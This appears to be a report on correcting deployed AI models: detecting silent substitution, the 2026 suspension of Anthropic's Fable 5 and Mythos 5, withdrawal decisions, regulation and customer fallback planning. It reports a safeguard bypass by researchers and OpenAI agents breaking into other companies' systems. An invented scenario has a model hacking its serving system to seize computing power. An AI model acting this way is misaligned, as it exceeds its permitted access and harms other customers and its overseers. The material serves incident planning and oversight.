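Partial substitution is difficult to detect. Under the formula, if a different model writes a random 10% of the answers, the distance falls to 1% of what it would be if that model wrote all of them, so the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. A company might also recognise the test prompts and send those to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the *Rank-Based Uniformity Test* so that its queries are harder for a company to distinguish from ordinary ones.

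Cai and colleagues got stronger evidence from *log probabilities*, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues found that the log probabilities of a single output token could reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many companies don't give customers these numbers, and a test this sensitive will also detect changes that make no practical difference.

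With a model like Llama, the tester can run the published weights to get a trusted set of answers. If only the developer can run the model, customers have to save answers before it changes. V4 Pro's users could have saved some before September 14 and compared them with later answers under the same model name. Ordinary customers could not have used this method to detect Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because it was there from the first day and they had no earlier answers from an unrestricted version.

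The test prompts also have to trigger the substitution. Thousands of questions about leases would not have revealed a safeguard that affected only requests about building language models. A customer who tests every week at the 5% significance level should also expect two or three false alarms a year, even if the model never changes.

These tests are therefore a poor replacement for a notice. They can show that something has changed, but not why, or whether the change matters to a particular application. The law firm would still have to rerun its own test cases to find out whether the change affects its work.

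Cai and colleagues also discuss how companies could use a *trusted execution environment* to prove which model they are running. This is a protected part of a computer that can produce a signed record of the software inside it. For a safeguard like Fable 5's, the record would have to cover the software around the model as well as the weights, because Anthropic could have weakened the answers by changing only the prompt.

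## When is full withdrawal the better response?

Full withdrawal is the only correction that works even when the developer can't identify the attackers, the dangerous requests or the faulty component, because nobody can use the model. But it also stops all the harmless uses, and a developer can end up withdrawing a model from everyone when the danger concerns only some users, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

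### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. By Friday the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials called Anthropic.

The two sides describe those calls differently. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that a White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix a problem.

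At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it required a licence to export either model or transfer it within the United States, and threatened penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to end access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

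Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains a copy of its status notice, timestamped about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The models returned in stages. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an added classifier. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited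 a little longer.

### Whether the danger justified the order

David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, defended the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass could produce something close to a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable 5 to reach the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

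Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few simple, known flaws. The Amazon report also contained one example of code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable models. If these tests are representative, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model.

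Anthropic's evidence is more specific than the government's, but Anthropic chose the tests and had a commercial reason to play down the danger. The government has published neither the order nor its legal basis, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own risk assessment. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

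Politics makes the order harder to judge. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new restrictions. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The administration maintained that the order was a security measure unrelated to its earlier disputes with the company, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

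On the published evidence, the bypass doesn't seem dangerous enough to justify almost three weeks without Fable 5. A suspension of a few days would be easier to defend, because officials couldn't know on the first evening how much further someone might take the technique. The case for suspending Mythos 5 was weaker still, because its users already had a model with fewer safeguards and gained little from a way around Fable 5's. The suspension also took a tool away from people who were using it to find and repair security flaws.

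### What customers' programs received

Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter for developers, reported that API requests for Fable 5 by name returned an error, while new sessions started on the user's default model or Opus 4.8. Unlike a classifier's refusal, an error shows up in ordinary monitoring.

Companies that resell access to Claude had to act too. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, on June 12 and apologised for the disruption. Netlify, which hosts websites, reported the next morning that requests to Fable 5 through its AI service were failing. It marked the incident as resolved on June 15, according to the copy of the notice in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). The model remained unavailable for another two weeks, so a customer who read only the status page could have wrongly believed it was back.

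LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* shows how a company that passes requests to many models can handle a withdrawal. A program that named Fable 5 received error code 410 ("Gone") and a message that the model had been deactivated. If the program let LLM Gateway choose the model, the service skipped Fable 5 and used another. Such a program keeps running, but its owner may not realise that a different model is answering. LLM Gateway attributed its suspension to a "usage-policy matter with Anthropic", so it may not have been responding to the government's order.

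Some customers also had legal questions to settle. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in its guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that export rules might apply to a customer whose own software gave foreign employees access to the models. It also advised companies to check their contracts and industry regulations before moving work to Opus 4.8. A bank that must validate each model it uses can't switch in an evening, even if the new model works perfectly.

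These notices show that requests failed, but not how many applications stopped working or what this cost anyone. The damage was probably limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Anthropic wrote that the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but having access to a model is very different from having built a business on it. Like Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay, the suspension is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer withdrew a model that companies had relied on for a year.

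*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found Fable 5 more restricted in coding and basic biology after the suspension than before it.

### How a narrow order became a full withdrawal

The order covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company therefore had to cut off Americans as well.

A developer can estimate where a request comes from, but location doesn't reveal nationality. A Brazilian engineer in Chicago has an American internet address and perhaps an American credit card. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to her in the United States as an export to Brazil. If she uses the model through her employer's software, the developer sees only the employer's account.

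Suppose a developer has a million users in the United States, of whom 50,000 are foreign nationals. An identity check that catches 98% of them would still leave 1,000 with access, and each could put the developer in breach of the order. The developer would also have to collect identity documents from the other 950,000 people, which it could not do in one evening.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as ports where officials can inspect equipment. But a hosted model has a chokepoint too, because every request passes through the developer's systems. Anthropic could therefore end all access within hours, but it did not know enough about who was sending the requests to let some of them through.

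The staged return supports this explanation. Mythos 5 came back first, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Its users were named organisations that the government could approve one by one, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

An order is much easier to follow without full withdrawal if it relies on something the developer can already observe. Anthropic could have blocked users outside the United States, though some would have disguised their location. It could also have blocked more cybersecurity requests from everyone, since it already had classifiers for that purpose. Neither measure would have satisfied an order based on nationality.

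### Conditions that favour withdrawal

Two of the invented cases in O'Brien and colleagues' framework end in withdrawal. In one, a user asks a copy of a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To gain computing power, that copy breaks into the system that carries other customers' requests and replaces some of them with its own.

By three o'clock, about 30% of answers are unrelated to the question. The automatic limit on access takes effect once customers have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, but it doesn't solve the problem. By five o'clock, the security team has found that the strange requests are all about biology and didn't come from the customers. It concludes that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the company's emergency plan and shuts the model down. Tests later show that the model itself hacked the system.

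The team was right not to wait for those tests, because almost any narrower measure would have required knowledge it didn't have. It would have needed to know who the attacker was to block them, or that the earlier version was safe to roll back the model. An unknown cause therefore favours withdrawal, at least until the developer has investigated. A danger shared across users also favours withdrawal, because an allowlist only determines which users remain exposed.

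The lack of a safe earlier version also favours withdrawal, because rolling back would otherwise be the most convenient alternative. After the shutdown, the company cancels further training of the model and asks other developers to keep models of similar size off the internet until someone has designed a test for this behaviour.

In the other case, the leaked weights help attackers get past a second company's filters. The company's model has been available for six months without serious misuse. Then its monitoring system detects a rise in attacks, and people on social media boast about their successes. The company automatically removes the users it catches, but others get through, and the model gives out dangerous information, including a method for making a biological weapon.

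Here the company knows the cause, but its *restrictions are easy to evade*. The harm is also *irreversible*, since the company can't recall instructions that someone has already copied. Each day of access could cause more such harm, whereas a customer who loses the model for a day can usually resume work afterwards. The company therefore withdraws the model, uses the leaked one to train better defences, tests the repair and then restores service.

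These conditions don't all justify withdrawing a model for the same length of time. If the cause of the danger is unknown, withdrawal is justified only until the developer finds it, while a danger the developer can't fix may justify permanent withdrawal. Irreversible harm is not a sufficient reason to withdraw a model if a reliable filter can prevent it.

Few of these conditions clearly applied to Fable 5. Anthropic knew which technique the Amazon researchers had used, and Opus 4.8 was available as a substitute. The best argument for a short withdrawal was that the existing classifier had failed to stop the technique and the new one wasn't ready.

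The method of withdrawal must also match the danger. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish removing a model from the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, and destroying it. Removal from the market is enough when the danger comes from customers. It would not have stopped the agents that broke into another company's systems from inside an OpenAI test in summer 2026, because they were not serving customers. A developer might have to cut the power to stop agents like these. It could also promise not to bring a model back until independent reviewers approve, which might reassure the public but would give the developer less control over the timing.

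### Reasons to keep a model running

Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. In the first week after release, most customers are still experimenting and can return to the model they used before. Two years later, some have rewritten their software around the new model, and their old one may no longer exist. A developer may therefore find it hardest to withdraw a model when a fault in it would affect the most people.

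For some customers, losing the model could be dangerous. If an ambulance service uses it to decide which calls are most urgent, a sudden withdrawal could delay help for someone having a heart attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such customers fall back to a less capable system or to human operators. But a service that has reduced its staff because the model worked well may not have enough people to take over. In that case the developer has to compare the risk of keeping the model available with the risk of withdrawing it.

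Customers may also move to a competitor that takes fewer precautions. O'Brien and colleagues worry that careful companies will therefore lose money by withdrawing models, at least until their less careful competitors have a serious incident of their own. Attackers can also switch, including to models with published weights, which nobody can withdraw. The framework includes no estimate of how many customers or attackers would switch.

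This is more a reason for rules that apply to every developer than a reason for one developer to leave a dangerous model in service. Shared insurance could also help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could cover part of the cost of withdrawing a model through an arrangement like the clubs in which shipowners pool large losses. The club would need strict rules, or a member might take more risks because the others would share the cost.

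### Comparing withdrawal with a partial measure

A simple invented example shows how these considerations fit together. Let *H* be the expected harm if the developer does nothing, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A partial measure, such as a stricter filter, removes 90% of that harm and causes disruption worth 5. Withdrawal removes all of the harm but causes disruption worth 40. The units could be millions of dollars. The total costs are

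partial measure: 0.1*H* + 5

withdrawal: 40

Withdrawal is better when 0.1*H* + 5 is greater than 40, or when *H* exceeds 350. If the partial measure removes only half the harm, the condition becomes 0.5*H* + 5 greater than 40, so withdrawal is better when *H* exceeds 70.

| Harm the partial measure removes | Better than doing nothing if *H* exceeds | Worse than withdrawal if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
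| 50% | 10 | 70 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 350 |
| 99% | 5.1 | 3,500 |

The choice therefore depends heavily on how well the partial measure works, which the developer may not know early in an incident. If it thinks the measure is equally likely to remove 90% or 50% of the harm, the expected reduction is 70%, and withdrawal becomes better once *H* exceeds about 117. So an unknown cause favours withdrawal even when the expected harm is moderate.

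*H* is also hard to estimate. Suppose a cyberattack would cause harm worth 20,000. If the model makes the attack 1% likely, *H* is 200 and the filter is the better choice, but at 2%, *H* is 400 and withdrawal is better. Nobody can measure the probability of a rare attack that accurately, so two sensible people could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

The example doesn't account for attackers switching to other models. If they can do half of the prevented harm elsewhere, the threshold doubles from 350 to 700. If they can do all of it elsewhere, as Anthropic believed of the work in the Amazon report, withdrawal causes disruption without reducing harm. Much of the disagreement over Fable 5 was about how much of the harm attackers could still do with other models.

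Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses, which would make such disagreements easier to settle. Under its draft, the score depends on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic is developing the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Governments might hesitate to rely on scores that developers give their own models.

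In the example, both measures are also available at once, but in June 2026 the new classifier did not exist yet, so the immediate choice was between the old safeguards and withdrawal. A developer in that position can withdraw the model first and restore it when the partial measure is ready. However, the disruption grows the longer the model is withdrawn, because a hospital that can manage for an afternoon with extra staff may not manage for three weeks.

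Adding up all losses in one unit hides who bears them. A thousand companies each losing an afternoon's work may add up to the same number as one death, but few people would consider the two equivalent. An average can also make a small chance of an epidemic look like a certain but minor loss. A developer might reasonably withdraw a model below the threshold if the worst outcome would be permanent.

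Who has the authority to decide also matters, because people's own interests may lead them to weigh harm and disruption differently. If a developer counts all the disruption but only a tenth of the harm, because most victims are strangers, it will prefer the 90% filter until *H* reaches 3,500. A government that fears blame for an attack and counts only a quarter of the disruption will order withdrawal once *H* exceeds about 88. The developer would leave many dangerous models in service, and the government would withdraw some that a filter could have made safe enough.

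### Who can order a correction

The developer can order any of the measures because it controls the model and the software around it. The decision may have to be quick. In the hijacking case, a team leader could shut the model down at night without asking the chief executive. O'Brien and colleagues compare this authority to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. They want a much higher bar for bringing a dangerous model back. This makes sense because a mistaken shutdown of a few hours usually does less damage than a mistaken return.

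A cloud company can stop offering a model on its own service or stop renting computers to the developer. It usually can't retrain the model or change the developer's classifiers, so it is better equipped to withdraw the model than to make a narrower fix.

The US government used export controls in June. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on rules that let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by sending a company a letter, without first consulting the public. Kessler confirmed to Congress that other departments did not review the letter, and said they didn't need to. The government can therefore act quickly, but fewer people check its decision.

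The extent of the power is unclear. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis for the June order plausible but uncertain. Anthropic complied, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks.

The rules that Rozenshtein describes concern foreign access, so they don't obviously allow the department to stop Americans from using a model. They also don't give it direct control over a classifier or a rollback. In practice, the department got both a full withdrawal and a new classifier, because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans and needed the department's agreement to restore the service.

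The government can also get a restriction by asking for one. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. An executive order signed that June had set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had other "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the system. Companies are less free to decline a request from an official who has just shown what can happen to those that do.

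Members of both parties criticised how the bureau uses its powers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process and technical standards. The main disagreement is therefore over how the government should decide, and on what evidence.

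The European Union has a more explicit power. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the published text of that part of the AI Act, the Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to

- comply with its legal duties;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised serious and well-supported concern about a danger to the EU as a whole;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

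The article doesn't mention rollbacks or substitutions, but either could count as a way to reduce a risk. The Commission may, but doesn't have to, hold talks with the developer first. If the developer of a model that poses such a risk offers to fix the problem during those talks, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. An offer like Anthropic's new classifier could become binding in this way.

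The Commission can back these measures with fines, although the article calls them requests. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Commission has so far used a milder power, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security and the monitoring of models already in use, and another, to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. It dates the requests to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean that a company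 has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

On September 11, after journalists asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 against any model.

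A developer may find a European withdrawal order easier to apply narrowly than Anthropic found the American one. A withdrawal from the European market depends mainly on where customers are, and developers can already block users by country, as OpenAI once did in Italy. Some Europeans would get around the block, but customers elsewhere could keep using the model.

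## How can developers and customers prepare for a correction?

When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, the company had no way to check nationality and no better classifier ready to offer instead. Developers can prepare for an order or a fault by deciding in advance who may act, which model will take over and which customers to call first. Customers can prepare mostly by making sure their software works with more than one model.

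### The developer's plan

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to set thresholds for each danger and the action to take when one is crossed. In their pathogen example, the developer restricts the model once there is clear evidence that someone has used it to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer also restricts it if someone uses it to design a harmless organism that requires similar skills, since this gives an earlier warning. One danger may need several thresholds, such as the model's score on a virology test and evidence of misuse.

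The threshold for acting should be low for mild measures and high for drastic ones, because a mistaken shutdown affects everyone who relies on the model. Too many false alarms also cause alert fatigue, where staff assume the next alarm is false too. Each alarm therefore needs a quick check to separate real incidents from errors and from approved activity, such as a security test the company arranged.

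Some measures have to be automatic because people are too slow. In 2012 a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, cost it $440 million in under an hour. For other measures, the plan should name the people who decide and their deputies, in case the chief executive can't be reached. O'Brien and colleagues suggest including lawyers, communications staff and outside experts in the response team as well as engineers.

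The COVID-19 vaccine trials are one example of shared authority. When a participant fell ill, the investigator told the company, which told the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. This process made a trial easy to pause but hard to restart, and it could be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. A developer that sells a model worldwide could face a similar wait if each government wanted to approve the model's return.

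A rollback goes faster if the older version is already running. A developer could keep it on 5% of its servers, so that when a rollback begins it can move safety-critical customers there immediately and load the older version onto other servers for everyone else. Keeping those servers in reserve ties up expensive chips, so the developer has to weigh the expense against the hours of delay it would avoid. It should also test the older version with its newest classifiers before an emergency.

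A developer needs to update its list of safety-critical customers regularly. In the invented case of the misused agents, the company discovered during the incident that it had left some out. A developer usually sees only an account name and a stream of requests, so it would have to ask customers what would happen if the model stopped for a day. The answer may show that the customer shouldn't depend on the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues give the extreme example of a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, where keeping AI out may be safer than relying on a fallback.

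The list also determines the order of notices. O'Brien and colleagues suggest first contacting safety-critical customers, such as the makers of mental health apps, to explain the problem and the available replacements. Commercial customers such as Slack form a second group. For individual subscribers, an email and a public announcement may be enough. The developer needs a telephone number for each customer in the first group, because an email sent to an ambulance service at 3 a.m. won't help if nobody is checking the inbox.

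Staff should rehearse the plan, including for dangers that nobody has described yet. For those, the plan can set out general levels of severity, temporary measures to use during an investigation, and the person to call next. There is little evidence on how much rehearsals help AI companies. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, credited preparation with reducing red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot in 2023, but he was describing his own company's work.

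Before restoring a model, the developer should test whether the repair works and whether it has caused new problems, ideally with help from outside auditors and *red teams* (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). For example, Fable 5's new classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique but also flagged more harmless programming requests. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that after the model returns, the developer review the root cause of the problem and why the original threat assessment missed it.

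### What current safety policies promise

The largest developers publish policies on severe risks, but these policies cover the decision to release a model in more detail than the effect on customers when the developer has to correct it.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all its publicly deployed models, the safeguards on each and how well they work. Anthropic must then keep to the safeguards it has described or report noteworthy changes, even temporary ones. This gives outsiders a way to find out whether Anthropic has weakened a safeguard since release.

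The policy also names decision makers, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and decide on deployment. They report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

But reports every few months can't replace an emergency plan. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, so an entire suspension could fall between two reports. Anthropic also promises extra risk analyses between reports, for example when it releases a much more capable model, but an incident or correction alone does not trigger one. The main sections of the policy don't include a plan for rollbacks or require Anthropic to notify customers or arrange fallbacks for critical ones. Anthropic may have such plans elsewhere, since it limits this policy to catastrophic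 risks and handles other obligations in separate documents.

OpenAI's main rule, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, also applies before release. The company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

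OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, which should help it notice dangers after release. CIO Dive reports that the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers incident response.

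METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). The comparison includes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which is based on capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. METR counts Google DeepMind among nine companies that commit to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready.

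METR found nine common elements in AI developers' safety policies, including capability thresholds, security and the timing of tests. None of them is a plan for customers when a developer has to change or remove the model they use. METR was looking for what the policies share, so it could have missed an unusual promise by one company. Still, customers should not assume that a developer's safety policy includes a plan to keep their software running.

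Governments could require such plans. O'Brien and colleagues point out that American financial firms must keep written incident response plans for their customers' data, and that operators of chemical plants have had to submit security plans for official approval. Approval would be especially useful for lists of safety-critical customers, because a regulator might notice that a hospital or power company had been left off.

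### What a fixed snapshot can and can't do

Choosing a snapshot instead of an alias protects an application from routine updates, so the customer can test a newer model before moving to it.

But the customer doesn't own a copy of the snapshot. In an emergency, the developer can stop serving it or put a stricter classifier in front of the same weights. With the new classifier, an application can request the same snapshot on Tuesday as it did on Monday and get refusals it didn't get before.

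Developers also retire old models and services, with notice ranging from a year for OpenAI's Assistants API to four days for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A company that needs six weeks to test a new model can cope with 60 days' notice, but with four days or none, it needs a tested replacement already in place.

Staying on one model snapshot for as long as possible can make the eventual move harder. By then, the team may have spent two years adjusting its prompts to the old model, and the people who wrote the original software may have left. Testing the likely replacement every few months spreads out the work of moving, even if the company doesn't switch.

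### A second model that is ready to use

A backup model is much more useful if the customer has already tested it. Another model from the same developer will probably need fewer changes to prompts and settings, but it may become unavailable at the same time if the danger affects several models or a government acts against the developer. A model from another company avoids this problem, but the customer has to maintain a second interface and check that it is allowed to send its users' data to that company.

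Developers should keep each model's name, settings and prompt together in one place, separate from the rest of the application's code. Staff can then switch models by changing one setting instead of searching through the code. Each model should have its own prompt, because an instruction that improves one model's output can worsen another's.

Requests have to fit the smaller of the two context windows, with an allowance for different tokenizers. Suppose the main model has a window of 1,000,000 tokens and the backup has 200,000. The backup splits the same text into 20% more tokens, and the company reserves 16,000 tokens for the answer. Measured in the main model's tokens, the largest safe input is

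(200,000 − 16,000) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 153,000 tokens

A company can still use the larger window for some tasks, as long as it knows which ones will stop working after a switch.

The application should also record each response's model name, to detect substitutions, and its stop reason, to detect refusals and answers cut off by a length limit. Anthropic warns that the wording of its refusal explanations can change, so the application should show that text to people rather than search it for particular phrases. It also has to handle refusals that have no category.

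Anthropic's machine-readable list of models doesn't include its default fallbacks, so customers have another reason to name their own. Automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers is still in beta and available only through its own API and one version of its service on Google Cloud. Elsewhere, customers have to use a component of Anthropic's software library or write the retry themselves.

Developers also need to test waiting times. When a classifier declines a request before the model has written anything, the user waits for the declined attempt and then for the fallback model's answer. An application that times out every request after a few seconds might cancel that answer just before it arrives.

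### A test suite of real cases

A company can check whether a backup model can do its work by saving real requests, removing personal data, writing down what a correct result looks like, and running the requests on both its current model and the backup. Public rankings won't give the company this information.

The number of cases determines which faults the company is likely to find. If a fault affects 1% of requests, 100 randomly chosen cases have a 63% chance of revealing it, and 300 cases have a 95% chance. This assumes that the fault appears every time an affected case is run, which it often doesn't. Xu and Wu found that a single run can easily miss a decline, so running each case about five times helps.

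A random sample will contain few of the rare cases that matter most. If one request in 2,000 involves a customer threatening suicide, 300 random requests will probably include none. The company should add such cases deliberately and report their results separately, so that a good average doesn't hide a dangerous failure.

The tests should check the model's actions as well as its answers. For an agent, this means running it on a copy of the company's database and comparing the final records with the correct ones. Otherwise, a model that writes a polite confirmation but pays the wrong refund might pass.

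### One substitution from start to finish

Suppose an online kitchen appliance shop has an AI assistant that handles 8,000 conversations a day, looks up orders and pays refunds. The assistant uses a snapshot of one developer's model, and the shop has tested an older model from the same developer as a backup.

At 2:02 on a Tuesday afternoon, the developer withdraws the main model because attackers have found a way around its safeguards. The shop's requests start returning errors, and an alarm goes off three minutes later. The engineer on duty finds an email from the developer explaining the withdrawal but giving no date for the model's return. The shop's plan allows her to switch models without asking anyone, so she changes the setting at 2:10.

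The backup model now answers new conversations, but the shop sends 100 requests a minute at this hour and its account allows only 60 for that model. The software therefore uses a fixed list of answers for common questions, such as how to return a kettle. The engineer asks the developer to raise the limit. Hundreds of the developer's other customers ask for the same thing that afternoon.

She also turns off the refund tool. About 400 of the shop's 8,000 daily conversations involve a refund. At six minutes each, handling these by hand takes 40 hours, which is one working day for five people. Handling all 8,000 would take 100 people, which the shop doesn't have. It therefore has a manual procedure for refunds only, with a form, a spending limit and a list of staff who know the procedure.

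Some customers were in the middle of a conversation when the main model became unavailable. The shop's own software keeps a record of every completed action, so the backup model can see that the shop has already refunded a toaster. If a refund was under way but the record doesn't show whether it went through, the software passes the conversation to a person.

That evening, the shop runs its 300 test cases on the backup model. The model had passed nearly all of them a month earlier, but now it gives wrong delivery dates in six. The week before, the shop had changed the date format in its order system and updated only the main model's prompt. The shop makes a small correction to the backup's prompt, and the six cases pass. On Wednesday morning, the engineer turns the refund tool back on for amounts under £50, and a person approves anything larger.

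The developer restores the main model the following Monday, with the same weights and a new classifier. The shop tests it again before moving back, because the classifier could block requests that used to work. Four of the 300 test cases are now blocked, all of them questions about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. This is probably because the classifier is meant to catch requests about chemical weapons. If the test cases are typical, about 100 customers a day would get no answer, so the shop arranges for the backup model to answer these questions.

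The team then sends 5% of new conversations to the main model for a day, checks the results and moves the rest. Conversations that began on the backup model finish there. Afterwards, the team permanently sends 2% of ordinary conversations to the backup model. A mistake such as the outdated date format will show up within days, while it affects only a few customers.

The shop's preparations kept the disruption to an afternoon of limited service and several days of extra work. Without a backup model, a shop would have lost its assistant for almost a week, or switched to a model it had never tested and let it pay refunds.

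### Contracts that leave room for corrections

A developer may hesitate to correct a model if doing so would break a contract. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a clause that explicitly allows deployment corrections and requires customers to have fallback plans, especially for safety-critical uses. They leave open which standard clauses in service contracts might hinder such corrections.

Developers can prepare by reviewing their uptime promises, which can make a shutdown expensive. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. Suppose a developer has to refund 10% of a customer's monthly bill if uptime falls below 99.9%, and 50% if it falls below 95%, which happens after 36 hours of interruption. If its customers pay $200 million a month in total, a shutdown would cost it $20 million in refunds after 43 minutes and a total of $100 million after 36 hours.

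The pressure to restore the model is therefore strongest in the first 36 hours, when the developer probably knows least about the danger. After that, the month's refund stops growing, although customers may start to leave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest exceptions for extraordinary situations so that such promises don't push a developer into restoring a dangerous model.

The contract's definition of uptime also affects whether customers get refunds. If only server errors count as interruptions, a full withdrawal will trigger refunds, but widespread classifier refusals or a substitute model's worse answers will not, because the system counts them as successful responses. The developer then has a financial reason to choose a narrower measure even when withdrawal would be safer, and customers who lose useful answers get no refund.

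A broad safety exception would let a developer avoid paying for an ordinary outage by calling it a safety measure. Customers could ask for an exception that applies only if the developer explains the danger in writing, and that expires after a fixed number of days unless an independent reviewer extends it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers might compensate individual subscribers with credits for lost time and commercial customers with money for business losses. The developer should work out these costs before release, because a bill it can't afford would discourage it from acting. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's safety policy, which gives the company a chance to catch a promise that would obstruct a correction.

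Even a good contract can only settle who pays. If a clinic promised to maintain a backup system and didn't, the developer may not be liable, but the clinic's patients still go without the service.

### Duties to inform customers and to plan for shutdown

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems, and keep it up to date. The documentation must explain what the model can and can't do and include technical details such as the maximum size of inputs and outputs (the Act's example is context window length). A developer that permanently shrank a model's context window would therefore have to update the documentation.

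This is a duty to describe the model, which is weaker than a duty to warn people before it changes. The article sets no deadline for telling customers about an emergency correction, so a company could receive accurate documentation of the new context window after its application had failed.

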